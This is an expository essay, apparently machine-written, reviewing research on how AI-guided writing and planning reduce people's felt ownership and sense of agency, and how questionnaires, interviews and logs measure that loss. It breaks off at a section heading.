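# Loss of felt authorship in AI-guided planning and writing, and designs meant to preserve it

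## What it means for a plan or a text to feel like one's own

Felt authorship is a person's sense of having made a text or a plan. It combines the feeling that the product is theirs with the feeling that they were in control while making it. Many people now write and plan under AI guidance, meaning AI help that sets the direction, order or content of the work. They often get a good result with less effort, but some say that the result is not theirs or that the system was in charge.

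A job applicant might paste an advertisement and her CV into a chatbot and ask for a cover letter. The chatbot returns a five-paragraph outline and then, at her request, a full draft. She swaps two adjectives, corrects a date and sends it. The letter is better than the one she would have written alone, and it took ten minutes instead of an evening. When a friend asks about it a week later, she shrugs and says it was fine, but she feels no connection to it.

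The applicant is hypothetical, but Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) measured something close to her shrug in *Who Owns the Text?*. They gave 176 people three writing tasks: an email without AI, a proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI coach called Emma. On a seven-point scale of how much the text felt like their own, the writers rated the cover letter about 0.85 points lower than the email. The AI-assisted tasks felt less laborious, and text quality stayed broadly similar. Emma offered one sentence at a time, and only when the writer pressed a button, so these writers handed over far less than the applicant did. Some of the gap may come from the difference between writing an email and writing a cover letter.

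### Psychological ownership and its three routes

The applicant lacks psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine" regardless of who legally owns it. The theory comes from management research in the late 1990s, when Pierce, Dirks and Kostova set out in *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations* to explain why employees come to treat jobs, products and ideas at work as their own. They defined psychological ownership as the feeling that a target, "or a piece of that target", is one's own. People can feel this way about words and ideas as well as objects. One of their examples is a 1933 observation of young children who held that a nursery rhyme was theirs if they had heard it first, and that nobody else could sing it without their permission. The children had not composed the rhyme, so making something is evidently only one of the ways people come to feel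 that it is theirs.

*The State of Psychological Ownership*, by Pierce, Kostova and Dirks, traces the feeling that something is one's own to three motives: the wish to have an effect on the world, the wish to define and express who one is, and the need for a place of one's own. A cover letter directly involves the second motive, since it presents the writer to a stranger.

The theory describes three routes by which the feeling develops, and AI guidance can bypass each of them. *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-written personal goals, lists them as control over the thing, intimate knowledge of it and investment of oneself in it.

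People come to feel that what they have shaped is their own by controlling it. The applicant controlled whether the letter was sent, but she did not choose its argument, because the chatbot's first draft already presented her two years in a warehouse as logistics experience.

People come to know a plan or text intimately by working on it for a long time. Someone who has struggled with a letter knows why the second paragraph comes before the third and what she regrets leaving out. An applicant who had an AI write her letter knows it roughly as well as the recruiter who reads it.

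The third route is investment of self, meaning the time, effort and judgement a person puts in. Someone who contributes only ten minutes and two adjectives has invested little. Chi and colleagues connect this route with the "IKEA effect", the finding that people value a product more when they have put work into assembling it, regardless of how good the product is.

Still, the loss need not be total, because the letter describes the applicant's own career and the definition allows for owning a piece of something. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025) interviewed 18 creative writers who had used an AI co-writing system and found that they meant three different things by ownership: the style was theirs, the ideas were theirs, or the effort was theirs. The applicant could say that the ideas were hers but not the style or the effort. If she were asked only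 "is this text yours?", she would have to decide which of the three the question was about.

### "Not mine" and "I was managed"

Two more terms, sense of agency and autonomy, are needed to describe the complaint about the process. Sense of agency is the feeling of controlling an action and its result, which *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) describes as being in the driving seat. Autonomy is the experience of acting from one's own will and not under outside pressure. In self-determination theory, an account of motivation by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, autonomy is a basic psychological need, along with competence and relatedness (connection with other people).

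*Vibe Interventions* (Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues, 2026) defines agency and autonomy separately, which is useful because a person can have one without the other. A clerk who stamps forms because a supervisor insists has little autonomy, despite controlling the stamp. A tenant who gladly lets a chatbot write to her landlord is acting from her own will, but she controls very few of the sentences. Chi and colleagues add that a goal can fit a person's values and still feel imposed.

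These terms distinguish two complaints that can occur separately. Suppose the applicant had asked the chatbot for three drafts, rejected two, told it to drop the paragraph about hobbies and sent the third. She was in charge throughout, much as a politician is in charge of a speechwriter, but the letter still does not feel like hers. Suppose instead that she used a system that asks twelve questions in a fixed order, does not let her skip any and pastes her answers unchanged into a letter. Every word is her own and she may well recognise herself in the result, but the system controlled how she worked, and she may resent that.

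The two feelings tend to move together. Carrera and colleagues cite earlier work in which writers who felt more control while writing with AI generally felt more ownership of the text. The theory of ownership would predict this, since control is one of its three routes to ownership. Although the two complaints are distinct, the correlation makes them harder to separate in data.

Being managed can also be hard to notice. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, distinguishes agency over decisions (I chose this), over actions (I moved my hand) and over outcomes (I made the light come on). Laboratory research has concentrated on outcomes, typically by having participants press a key and hear a tone. A chatbot doesn't change that kind of agency, because the applicant still pressed "send" and the letter went. It influences the decision earlier, by making some options salient and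 framing the trade-offs between them. A person can therefore be sure that she pressed the button but be wrong, or at least unsure, about who formed the intention. Kong predicts that AI suggestions will lower people's sense of having made the decision but not their sense of having caused the outcome. This is a proposal for experiments, not yet a finding. In the closest evidence Kong cites, coercion reduced measures of agency even though participants carried out their actions normally, but a chatbot's suggestion is much milder than coercion.

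The feeling also does not reliably match the facts. Moore distinguishes the background feeling of agency, which accompanies actions without reflection, from the judgement people make when they have to say who did something. Either can be wrong. Most pedestrian-crossing buttons in New York do nothing, because timers run the lights, and most people who press them do not notice. Moore also describes cab drivers in St. Louis who threw dice harder when they needed a high number. An "approve" button that changes nothing might similarly make a writer feel in charge.

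Moore reviews a theory by the psychologist Daniel Wegner that suggests why AI drafts may weaken a writer's sense of agency. According to the theory, people feel that they caused an act when the thought of it came first, the thought fits the act, and nothing else could plausibly have caused it. The applicant's letter meets the first two conditions well enough but fails the third, because she knows that the AI is another plausible cause.

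### Whose name is on it, and who answers for it

Declared authorship, meaning whose name a person puts on a work or who they say made it, can differ from felt authorship, and often does with AI-generated text. A byline is therefore poor evidence of whether the person named feels like the author. Chi and colleagues summarise 2024 research by Draxler and colleagues in which participants often did not consider AI-generated text their own or themselves its authors, yet did not publicly name the AI as the author. According to Carrera and colleagues, participants in the same research were more willing to claim authorship of a text when an AI had helped them than when another person had.

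Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, offers a third way of settling authorship, in which an author is whoever can answer for the work, regardless of who feels like the author or whose name is on it. Bjerre is replying to the Danish culture minister, Zenia Stampe, who confronted the entrepreneur Martin Thorborg on television about using AI while writing his autobiography and concluded that he had not written the book himself. Bjerre argues that Stampe wrongly assumes every operation the machine performs leaves less authorship for the human. That assumption relies on a picture of the author as the sole origin of a text, which Roland Barthes attacked more than half a century ago on the grounds that writers use a language they did not invent and concepts they inherited. Michel Foucault then treated the author's name as a device for attaching texts to someone,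 which varies through history. Bjerre draws the definition of an author from Barthes and Foucault. On this view, AI does harm only when the division of labour erodes a person's capacity to understand, evaluate, redirect and answer for what they put out.

Bjerre's main empirical support is a 2026 trial in which 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic cases. They averaged 75 per cent with conventional resources, 82 per cent when the AI gave a second opinion after their own first judgement, and 85 per cent when the AI went first and they evaluated its assessment. Bjerre concludes that outside help can improve a doctor's judgement while the doctor remains responsible. That seems right, but the clinicians scored highest when the AI went first, and the scores do not measure whether they felt that the diagnosis was theirs.

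The whole argument has the same gap. The applicant may easily pass Bjerre's test, since every fact in the letter is true, she could defend each line at interview, and she would take the blame for a mistake, yet she still shrugs. A defender of Bjerre could say that the shrug comes from the old picture of the author and will fade as people give that picture up. It may fade, but an argument about what authorship is cannot show that it will. Answerability and felt ownership are still connected through understanding, because a person has to understand a text to answer for it, and knowing something well can also make it feel like one's own. Guidance that leaves the applicant unable to explain her own letter damages both.

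### What guidance can take over

How much the applicant gave up depends on which parts of writing the chatbot did. The standard division comes from a 1981 paper by Linda Flower and John Hayes, which Thomson (2026) still finds apt in *the process of writing*. Flower and Hayes distinguished planning, translating (putting ideas into sentences, usually called drafting) and reviewing, or revising. Any of these processes can interrupt another, so a writer may plan in the middle of a sentence or revise a thought before writing it down. In *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, Hayes later removed planning and reviewing from the model as separate processes and added motivation and transcription, the work of getting words onto the page.

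The three labels are still useful for saying where an AI stepped in. But an AI that "only did the outline" contributed more than the phrase suggests, because a writer who would have discovered her main point halfway through the third paragraph now has one before she begins. Similarly, anyone who accepts a finished draft also accepts the plan inside it.

It therefore helps to ask who starts each step in a system, who makes the decisions and who chooses the words. In the editor that Zhang and colleagues built, the writer presses a button to start, the AI writes a sentence, and the writer decides whether to keep it. With an AI outline, the AI decides on the content and order, and the person chooses the words. A system that leads its user through fixed questions starts every step and leaves the wording to the user. Research on agency and credit makes similar distinctions. *What is new with Artificial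 Intelligence?* describes a proposal that divides the sense of agency into senses of intentionality, initiation and control. Ahmed and colleagues cite a study in which the credit people gave a contributor varied with the type, amount and initiative of the contribution. A reasonable guess is that people who don't choose the words mostly feel that the result isn't theirs, people who don't start the steps mostly feel managed, and people who don't make the decisions feel some of both.

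### How to read the numbers

Most of the evidence on such guesses comes from ratings. Zhang and colleagues found a drop of 0.85 on a seven-point scale, which is about a seventh of the six-point range between the lowest and highest answers. Because this is an average, every writer's rating may have dropped a little, or a minority's may have dropped a lot while the rest felt no difference. The starting point also matters, because people whose rating falls from 6 to 5 still agree that the text is theirs, unlike those whose rating falls from 4 to 3.

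Because studies use different scales, researchers often report Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores around their average). By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the experiment by Chi and colleagues, with 470 participants, people who received AI-written goals felt less ownership than people who wrote their own (d = 1.38). If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve of equal width, the average person who wrote their own goals felt more ownership than about 92 per cent of those who received AI-written ones. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a d of 1.38 would be a gap of about two points, and a gap of 0.85 points would be a d of a little under 0.6.

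Chi and colleagues tested whether AI authorship weakens commitment to a goal by weakening ownership. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. The analysis estimates how much AI authorship lowers ownership (*a*) and how strongly ownership is associated with commitment among people whose goals had the same kind of author (*b*). In the simplest version, the indirect effect through ownership is *a* × *b*, and the direct effect is the rest of the total. They found that ownership accounted for all of the effect on motivation and part of the effect on what people did over the following two weeks.

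Such results need some caution because only *a* is a causal estimate. The experimenters randomly assigned who received AI-written goals, but they could not randomly assign feelings of ownership, so *b* is a correlation. A participant who liked her goals might have rated both her ownership and her commitment higher for that reason alone.

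## How questionnaires, interviews and logs detect the loss

In their mediation analysis, Chi and colleagues measured ownership as the average of four answers on a seven-point scale. Participants rated their agreement that they felt "a very high degree of personal ownership" for their three goals, that these felt like *their* goals, and that they had a strong personal connection to them. The researchers reverse-coded the fourth statement, "It is difficult for me to think of these goals as being mine," so that strong disagreement counts as 7 and strong agreement as 1.

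A reverse-coded item can help identify people who agree with everything. Someone who ticks 6 four times without reading gets the odd pattern of 6, 6, 6 and 2 once the item is reversed, but so does an otherwise careful participant who overlooks the word "difficult".

None of the four statements mentions control, effort or how the goals came about. This is defensible because the theory treats control as a route to ownership, and testing that claim requires measuring the two separately. But it also means the scale covers only the complaint "this is not mine".

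Other teams use the same word for different things. Zhang and colleagues averaged four items on ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection. In *AI Personalization Paradox*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied writing suggestions based on passages the writer had highlighted. They averaged three items: being the author of the text, being the main contributor to its content and being "totally accountable" for it. The applicant with the cover letter would take the blame for a mistake in it but feels no connection to it. She would probably score higher on the second scale than on the first, even though her feelings were the same.

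Researchers can also adapt an existing questionnaire. *The New Social Image* (2026) adapted nine items from the Psychological Ownership Questionnaire, which Avey and colleagues published in 2009 for use at work. Its subscales include territoriality, the wish to guard what is one's own. But the participants had watched videos of workplace scenes involving an AI and imagined themselves in them, so even with a well-tested questionnaire, they were rating ownership of work they had never done.

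Researchers report Cronbach's alpha to show that several items belong together. It rises towards 1 as the answers agree more closely. For *k* items with similar spread and an average correlation of *r*, alpha is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Qin and colleagues' three ownership items have an alpha of 0.91, which implies an average correlation of about 0.77. Alpha measures only consistency, so three rewordings of an irrelevant question would also have a high alpha.

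### Items on control, autonomy and credit

Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, measured control and ownership separately. They had 800 people prepare for a humanitarian negotiation, some with AI and some without. Their scale for "decision agency" has three items:

- "I had control over how I prepared my negotiation answers."
- A statement that the participant could decide which information or suggestions to use, revise or ignore.
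- "The system constrained me in ways that limited my control over the preparation."

The researchers reverse-coded the last item and averaged all three. On their ownership scale, people rated how much the result felt like their own work, how responsible they felt for its content, and how well it matched their own reasoning. The researchers kept the scales separate because a person can direct an AI without writing any of its output.

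The agency items are better than most, but the timing of the survey may have made them less sensitive. After the preparation, everyone spent up to 17 minutes writing answers without access to the AI, and only then rated their control. A participant asked about "my negotiation answers" may well have been thinking of that writing. The preparation also had a 15-minute timer in every group, so some people who felt constrained may have been reacting to the time limit. Either problem would make the groups' agency scores more similar, and the scores hardly differed.

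Qin and colleagues call one of their scales "autonomy". One of its three items asks whether writers felt that they did the writing themselves, with the AI as their assistant. The other two are about whether the outcome matched the writer's intention and plan, and whether the writer had full control over the content. The item on intention comes close to autonomy as self-determination theory defines it, but the item on control is about agency and the item on assistance is about who played which role. None of the three is about pressure. A fall in this score is therefore better evidence of lost agency than of lost autonomy.

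The same questionnaire asked writers to rate their own contribution to the core ideas, the organisation, the wording and the work overall, and then to rate the AI's contribution to the same four. The ratings are separate, so a writer can give both sides a 6. This suits people who feel that both contributed a great deal, but the ratings don't show how writers would divide the credit. The alpha for the AI's credit is only 0.76, equivalent to an average correlation of about 0.44 between the items. One plausible reason is that a writer can credit the AI with the wording but not the ideas, a difference that is lost when the ratings are averaged.

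Chi and colleagues instead used a single slider from 0 to 100, on which participants answered "To what extent do you feel YOU authored these goals?" The slider served as a manipulation check, a test of whether participants had noticed the difference the experimenters created. Participants who only retyped goals that an AI had generated from their written reflections still gave an average rating of 36, with a standard deviation of 31. Presumably some counted their reflections as authorship and others counted only the wording of the goals.

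Percentages that people volunteer in interviews have the same ambiguity. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a study of an AI writing assistant, seven participants put their own contribution at roughly 75 to 85 per cent. One chose 80 to 85 because the experiences in the text were their own, while acknowledging that the assistant had formulated most of the words. A user of *PeerPen* (2026), a tool for writing replies in online mental health support, described the split as about 50-50, but was talking about effort. Asking for separate percentages for ideas and words would remove some of this confusion, but people may still disagree about whether an argument the AI suggested and they approved counts as their idea.

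### An invented example of what an average hides

Suppose the applicant had used the system that leads her through twelve fixed questions and pastes her answers into a letter. The numbers here are invented. On the three ownership items of Ma and colleagues, she answers 7, 6 and 6, an average of 6.3. On the agency items, she answers 2 for control and 3 for being able to decide what to use. She answers 6 for "the system constrained me", which becomes 2 after reverse-coding, so her average agency score is 2.3.

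Averaging the two scales into one "felt authorship" score would give the first applicant 4.3, just above the midpoint of 4, and make her look like someone with no strong feelings. The applicant who ordered three drafts from a chatbot and rejected two might score 2.3 on ownership and 6.3 on agency, which also averages 4.3. Permission to skip questions would help the first applicant but not the second, who would need to write more of the letter herself.

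Combining ownership and agency ratings into one score can hide an interface's effects in an experiment. If a new interface raises ownership ratings by one point and lowers agency ratings by one point, the combined score stays the same, and the researchers conclude that the interface made no difference.

### Nine questions in place of one

*A Paradigm for Creative Ownership*, by Polimetla, Gero and Glassman, divides ownership into nine dimensions drawn from philosophy, psychology and research on human-computer interaction. It turns each dimension into a question about a finished piece of work.

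| Group | Dimension | What the person rates |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Embodiment | How far the work expresses their values, personality and identity |
| Person | Occupancy | How often they find themselves thinking about it |
| Person | Recognition | How much recognition they get for it from others |
| Process | Control | How much control they had over the creative decisions |
| Process | Intentionality | How deliberately they made those decisions |
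| Process | Effort | How much physical or mental effort they put in |
| System | Production | How closely they worked with the product physically |
| System | Abstraction | How closely they worked with it conceptually |
| System | Interdependence | How independent they were while making it |

"System" here means the setting in which someone works, including collaborators and tools. The distinction between "system" and "process" matters for AI guidance. A person who fills in a paint-by-numbers kit makes few creative decisions but paints every stroke, so she scores low on control and high on production. A patron who commissions a painting supplies the vision but does none of the painting. Many users of image generators are in a similar position to the patron.

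The researchers tried the questions on 21 creative professionals, including dancers, a novelist and an architect. Each rated one project that felt strongly theirs and one that did not. All nine ratings were higher for the owned projects. Ratings of the disowned projects were far more scattered, which suggests that people lose ownership in different ways. This is the main reason to report a profile of ratings rather than only a total. If two people have the same low total, one may have lost control and the other the original idea, and a designer would have to treat those cases differently. People also weight the dimensions differently. Recognition made a filmmaker feel more ownership of the work, whereas a fibre artist gave little thought to how others would receive it.

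The profile also makes it easier to compare studies. Polimetla and colleagues matched the concepts in ten earlier papers to the profile's dimensions and found that most concerned embodiment, abstraction, interdependence or control. None covered occupancy, recognition or production.

The test was fairly easy to pass, though. Participants chose their own extreme cases and rated their overall ownership of each before answering the nine questions, so a wish to be consistent would alone have pushed their answers in the expected direction. Some dimensions also suit a novel better than an email, since few people receive recognition for an email. The framework also counts control as part of ownership, whereas Ma and colleagues treat the two as separate. Polimetla and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is open to debate. Because of it, a total over the nine questions would repeat the mistake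 in the invented example, but the separate control rating would still help distinguish "not mine" from "I was managed".

### Interviews and paired recall

Ratings show how large a loss is but rarely why it happened. In a semi-structured interview, the researcher asks everyone the same prepared questions but can follow up on unexpected answers. Polimetla and colleagues interviewed each person for 45 to 60 minutes. They first asked about the two projects in general terms, then introduced the nine questions, and finally asked what was missing.

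Before seeing the questions, participants talked mainly about embodiment, control and abstraction, and only three explicitly mentioned recognition. Afterwards, several called recognition very important. The questions may have reminded them of something real or suggested a respectable answer. An interviewer cannot easily tell which, so it is wise to collect the unprompted account first, as these researchers did.

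To analyse the transcripts, researchers cut them into short passages, label each with a "code" and merge similar codes into a manageable set of themes. Coders can interpret the same passage differently. For example, one might file the invented remark "It kept asking me things I'd already decided" under wasted time and another under loss of control. Teams therefore often have two people code the same material independently and calculate Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance. If they agree on 85 per cent of passages and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70.

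Written messages can be analyzed the same way. Ma and colleagues had two coders label 400 chat messages by purpose, without knowing which interface each message came from. After the coders settled their disagreements, the researchers used the labels as the standard for a classifier that sorted all 2,992 messages.

In paired recall, each person describes a project that felt like their own and one that did not. Because the comparison is within the same person, it matters less that some people give generous ratings. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) turned the method into a written survey in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*. Respondents described, in random order, two recent tasks they had done with AI, one whose result felt like theirs and one whose result did not.

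Paired tasks usually differ in more than ownership. In the interviews with creative professionals, the project people felt was theirs was often personal, while the one they did not feel was theirs was often a paid job. People also pick memorable cases, so the method misses forgettable work, which may well include most AI-written text. The method also demands a lot of respondents. In the survey by Wei and colleagues, only 49 of the 104 people who reached the task descriptions described both tasks.

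The wording of that survey also makes some answers hard to interpret. In the introduction to each task, respondents read that they should consider how much they had shaped its direction and how independently they had worked. Many later explained ownership in terms of who had led the process, but some of them may have been repeating the instructions. Another question combined whether they were proud of the result with whether they would be comfortable telling others about the AI, so a "yes" might apply to only one of the two.

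A retrospective interview relies less on memory when software has logged each step of the participant's writing session with the AI. The interviewer goes through the log with her and can ask why she kept a particular sentence from the AI, instead of asking whether she felt in control. Her explanation may still be a reconstruction, but it concerns something that happened. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) shows why the log helps. People had trouble remembering which contributions had come from the AI, especially when they had mixed their own work with the AI's, and they were overconfident in their answers.

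### What logs add

A log is a time-stamped record of what happened on the screen. Zhang and colleagues recorded insertions, deletions and replacements, and estimated what fraction of the words in the final draft came from accepted suggestions. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) studied a chatbot that does not generate text until the writer has set out a position and a supporting argument. That study also recorded pauses and pastes.

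Qin and colleagues derived several ratios from such records. If a writer accepts 200 words from the AI, revises 50 of them and submits a 400-word essay, her revision intensity is 50 / 200, or 0.25. Her reliance score is the 150 unchanged words divided by the essay's 400, or about 0.38. A second writer who accepted 150 words and changed none would have the same reliance score for an essay of the same length, but a revision intensity of 0. Together, the two ratios distinguish writers who revised the AI's text from those who left it unchanged.

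Pasting text is also different from keeping it. To trace how writers reused the reading material, Su and colleagues counted logged pastes and the finished essays that contained a run of at least eight words copied from a source. They also measured the share of each essay that such runs covered. A pasted paragraph that the writer later deletes affects only the first measure.

All these measures track wording, so a writer who reads the AI's suggestion, likes the argument and types it out in her own phrasing gets a reliance score of zero. A log of the editor also can't show that she asked another chatbot on her phone. Several of the experiments blocked pasting from outside, but writers could still read outside text. Logs are most useful for checking people's claims about how much they wrote. A person who claims 80 per cent of the words but wrote 30 per cent has either misremembered or counted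 something other than words.

### Single items, leading labels and early ratings

Some studies measure ownership with one question. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), participants rated from 0 to 4 how personally responsible they felt for a product pitch. Su and colleagues used one item for control over the process and one for ownership ("I would feel comfortable publishing this essay under my name"). Single items are quick to answer, but if a participant misreads one, the score is distorted and researchers have no other item to check it against.

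The publishing item has a more serious weakness because it concerns declared authorship rather than felt ownership. The applicant was comfortable enough to send her letter, while another person may refuse to publish an essay she wrote alone because she thinks it is bad. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) recommends recording claims of authorship alongside ownership because the two seem to exist independently. Used alone, the publishing item can therefore miss a loss of ownership or indicate one that did not occur.

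Answer labels can also influence how people respond. Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, tested a tool that shows users how an AI has interpreted their prompt and lets them correct that interpretation before the AI makes an image, story or video. The eight participants, all from the institution where the tool was built, first read a definition of sense of agency as the feeling of being in control of one's actions and their outcomes. They then rated the tool's effect on agency, ownership, control and authorship on a scale from "diminished" through "preserved" to "augmented".

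Average ratings of agency and control correlated at 0.95 across participants. That figure is very uncertain because there were only eight participants, and they had just been given a definition that equated agency with control. The labels were also suggestive, since designers tend to use words like "augmented" to describe a success. One question offered "reduced" and "diminished" as separate answers, although neither is clearly worse in ordinary English.

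Most participants rate their ownership within minutes of finishing, when they still remember which sentences the AI supplied and have had no chance to use the result. Chi and colleagues are an exception, having repeated their ownership scale after two weeks with the goals displayed again. Later ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, because people remember poorly what came from an AI, and a writer's sense of ownership could recover simply because she has forgotten who wrote the text. Asking about attribution again at the same time would help researchers detect this.

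### Which instruments could detect feeling managed

Ownership scales mostly cannot detect a loss of felt authorship. The applicant who answered twelve fixed questions, for example, would agree that the letter is hers, reflects her reasoning and is her responsibility. Logs of accepted text would not show her complaint either, because she wrote every word of the letter.

The most direct item is the statement about being constrained by the system, as long as researchers report its score separately as well as in an average. Su and colleagues asked users of the AI versions whether the way the support arrived had disrupted their writing flow. That question would pick up some of the same irritation, but not from users whom the system managed without interrupting them. The control question in the nine-part framework concerns creative decisions, so it might miss someone who made all the decisions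 but resented the order in which she had to make them.

It would also help to ask people where they think a constraint comes from. A photographer interviewed by Polimetla and colleagues said that limits set by the medium or by oneself did not affect ownership, while limits imposed by other people reduced it. A fixed sequence of questions from an AI could feel like either kind. None of the scales described here distinguishes between these two kinds of limit or includes a question about whether the person felt pressured to go along.

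Open conversation can reveal why people feel no ownership of their work, which a low ownership rating doesn't explain. When Wang and Pushkarna discussed their tool with participants, one said they felt no ownership of the product because they had chosen among options at every step and, by the end, no longer knew whether the result was what they had wanted.

Self-report cannot show whether an AI is steering what people write, however well the questions are worded. People interviewed for *Reactive Writers* (2026) were confident that they controlled their writing. They could accept or reject each suggestion, but they could not choose which ideas the AI presented. A questionnaire would have correctly recorded their feeling of control. To find out whether the AI was steering them, researchers have to log every option it offered and compare what people write when the options differ.

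## Experiments on writing: how much the AI writes, and at which stage

Writers' sense of ownership of a text falls most when an AI writes the draft, and much less when it only helps them plan. In *From Planning to Revision*, Gero, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this by randomly dividing 253 people, each writing a short essay, into four groups. The first group had no AI. The second had AI suggestions only while planning. The third made their own outlines, received a full AI draft based on their outline and edited that draft themselves. The fourth planned and drafted alone, then had AI suggestions for revision.

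Planning help lowered writers' sense of ownership slightly, revision help lowered it somewhat more, and having the AI write the draft lowered it by far the most. The main measure was writers' rating of a single statement, "I feel this piece of writing is truly mine". According to a machine-written summary of *From Planning to Revision*, ratings fell by 1.65 points when the AI wrote the draft, which would be a large fall on either a five-point or a seven-point scale.

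Attribution showed a similar pattern. In the same summary, writers who had edited an AI draft credited the AI with 57 per cent of the text and 27 per cent of the ideas, compared with 10 to 24 per cent of the text and 11 to 16 per cent of the ideas in the planning and revision groups. The 27 per cent is surprising, because these writers had made their outlines without any AI. One explanation is that an outline that contains only "a tax would cut consumption" leaves whoever writes the draft to find the reason and the example. Another is that people struggle to tell an idea from the fluent sentence that expresses it. One participant said, "The ideas were mine, but what resulted was not".

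Editing the AI's draft did not make up for this. *Write the bad first draft yourself*, a training module on using AI at work, reports that in the same experiment people changed an AI draft more than others changed their own prose, yet about nine in ten of the AI's five-word sequences survived. A 250-word draft contains 246 overlapping five-word sequences, and replacing one word in the middle of the text breaks five of them. About five scattered replacements would therefore break the missing tenth, so the applicant who swapped two adjectives and corrected a date in her cover letter was not unusual in editing so little.

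### Better essays, weaker ownership

The AI drafts, which reduced writers' sense of ownership the most, also led to the highest-scoring essays. According to the machine-written summary, essays that began as AI drafts averaged 7.27 on a nine-point scale adapted from the IELTS English examination, compared with 5.69 for essays written without AI. Averages for essays with planning help (5.85) and revision help (5.79) were only slightly higher than for those written without AI.

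Planning help lowered writers' sense of ownership only slightly, and it improved the essays by only 0.16 points. Many writers ignored the AI's planning suggestions or found them redundant. Ownership may have fallen so little because they used few of the suggestions, so this result is weak evidence about an applicant who adopts a chatbot's whole five-paragraph outline.

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment from July 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Thirty people each produced four postcards from New York. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of one written by GPT-3, an early language model, chose one from three AI-written options and accepted one AI-written postcard unchanged. The more influence people had over a text, the more they felt that it was theirs. Half of the participants used a version of the model trained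 on their own writing, and the others were only told that they did. The two groups did not differ in their sense of ownership, but with 15 people in each, the comparison could detect only a large difference.

Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, varied how much text the AI offered. Each of their 131 participants wrote one argumentative piece without AI, one with next-sentence suggestions and one with next-paragraph suggestions. On a scale from 1 to 20, sentence suggestions lowered ownership by 3.65 points and paragraph suggestions by 5.65, or about 19 and 30 per cent of the scale's range. Zhang and colleagues later found a fall of 14 per cent of the range with an AI that offered single sentences.

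Paragraph suggestions raised quality by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, but sentence suggestions lowered it by 0.29. Writers who received single sentences therefore lost some ownership and also produced slightly worse text. Dhillon and colleagues suggest that isolated sentences distracted people from the piece as a whole. Paragraph suggestions mostly helped people who did not write regularly, whose scores rose by 0.53 points. Professional writers did not measurably improve, although only about seven took part. An experienced writer could plausibly lose some ownership without producing better text.

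In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) offered 379 people a choice between $3 for writing a short essay or story alone and a random amount between $1.50 and $4.50 for writing it with ChatGPT. Some could have ChatGPT polish their own text, while others could have it write the first draft. People were willing to give up an average of $0.85, more than a quarter of the $3 fee, to have ChatGPT write the first draft.

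People who took the AI draft nevertheless felt less ownership than those who wrote alone. Those who took it for essays also felt less pride in the result and enjoyed the work less. They may not have foreseen this, since they had seen only a two-minute video of the tool when they chose, or they may have thought an easier job was worth it. Because participants chose how to write, the groups may also have differed from the start. Li and colleagues adjusted for measured characteristics, such as confidence in writing, but people who cared little about the essay may have been especially willing to let ChatGPT draft it.

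The size of the trade-off also depends on what graders count as quality. A rubric that rewards fluency and structure favours what language models do well. In Li and colleagues' experiment, AI help reduced grammar and spelling mistakes but made no detectable difference to coherence, and texts that began as AI drafts resembled one another more. A grader who reads one essay at a time cannot see that resemblance, but an applicant might care more about sending a letter that reads like many others than about a small punctuation error.

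### Pasting an answer or improving one's own draft

Many people would accept some loss of ownership to produce competent text quickly at work. Elena Hayoung Lee, Yidan Yin and two colleagues tested whether the way people use AI changes that loss, in an experiment published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. About 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management did writing tasks that resembled their daily work. One group wrote without AI, another copied and pasted AI output, and the third wrote a draft and then used AI to refine it.

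Penn State's press release *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* reports that people who pasted AI text felt nearly 20 per cent less ownership of their writing than people who wrote unaided. Pasting also lowered people's belief that they could do the task without AI (self-efficacy) and their feeling that the work was meaningful, each by nearly 10 per cent. People who used AI to refine their own drafts gave ratings similar to those of unaided writers.

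Unsurprisingly, people felt little ownership of text they were told to paste. The other AI group, which drafted first, showed no detectable loss of ownership. Gero and colleagues' revision group also drafted first, but its ownership did fall. Sample size may be one reason for the difference. With about 90 people in each group, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.42 in Cohen's d, so it could easily miss a small loss. The two teams also used different tasks and ownership questions. "A much smaller loss" is a safer description of both results than "no loss".

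After the first task, people who had pasted AI text reported up to 29 per cent more enjoyment and satisfaction than unaided writers. Everyone then did a second task without AI. After it, those who had pasted were 21 per cent less satisfied with the result than people who had written unaided both times, and their self-efficacy and sense of meaning also remained lower. Refining one's own draft with AI protected against the drop in satisfaction.

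Yin warns that passive reliance can erode employees' confidence and make them enjoy their jobs less in the long term. That may be right, but the experiment took only 20 to 30 minutes. Writing alone may be disappointing right after an AI has done it in seconds, and the disappointment may pass by the next morning. Satisfaction may also have dropped because the writing was worse. Dhillon and colleagues found that text quality fell when people went back to writing alone after getting paragraph suggestions, possibly because they had come to rely on the AI.

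### Whether people will answer for the text

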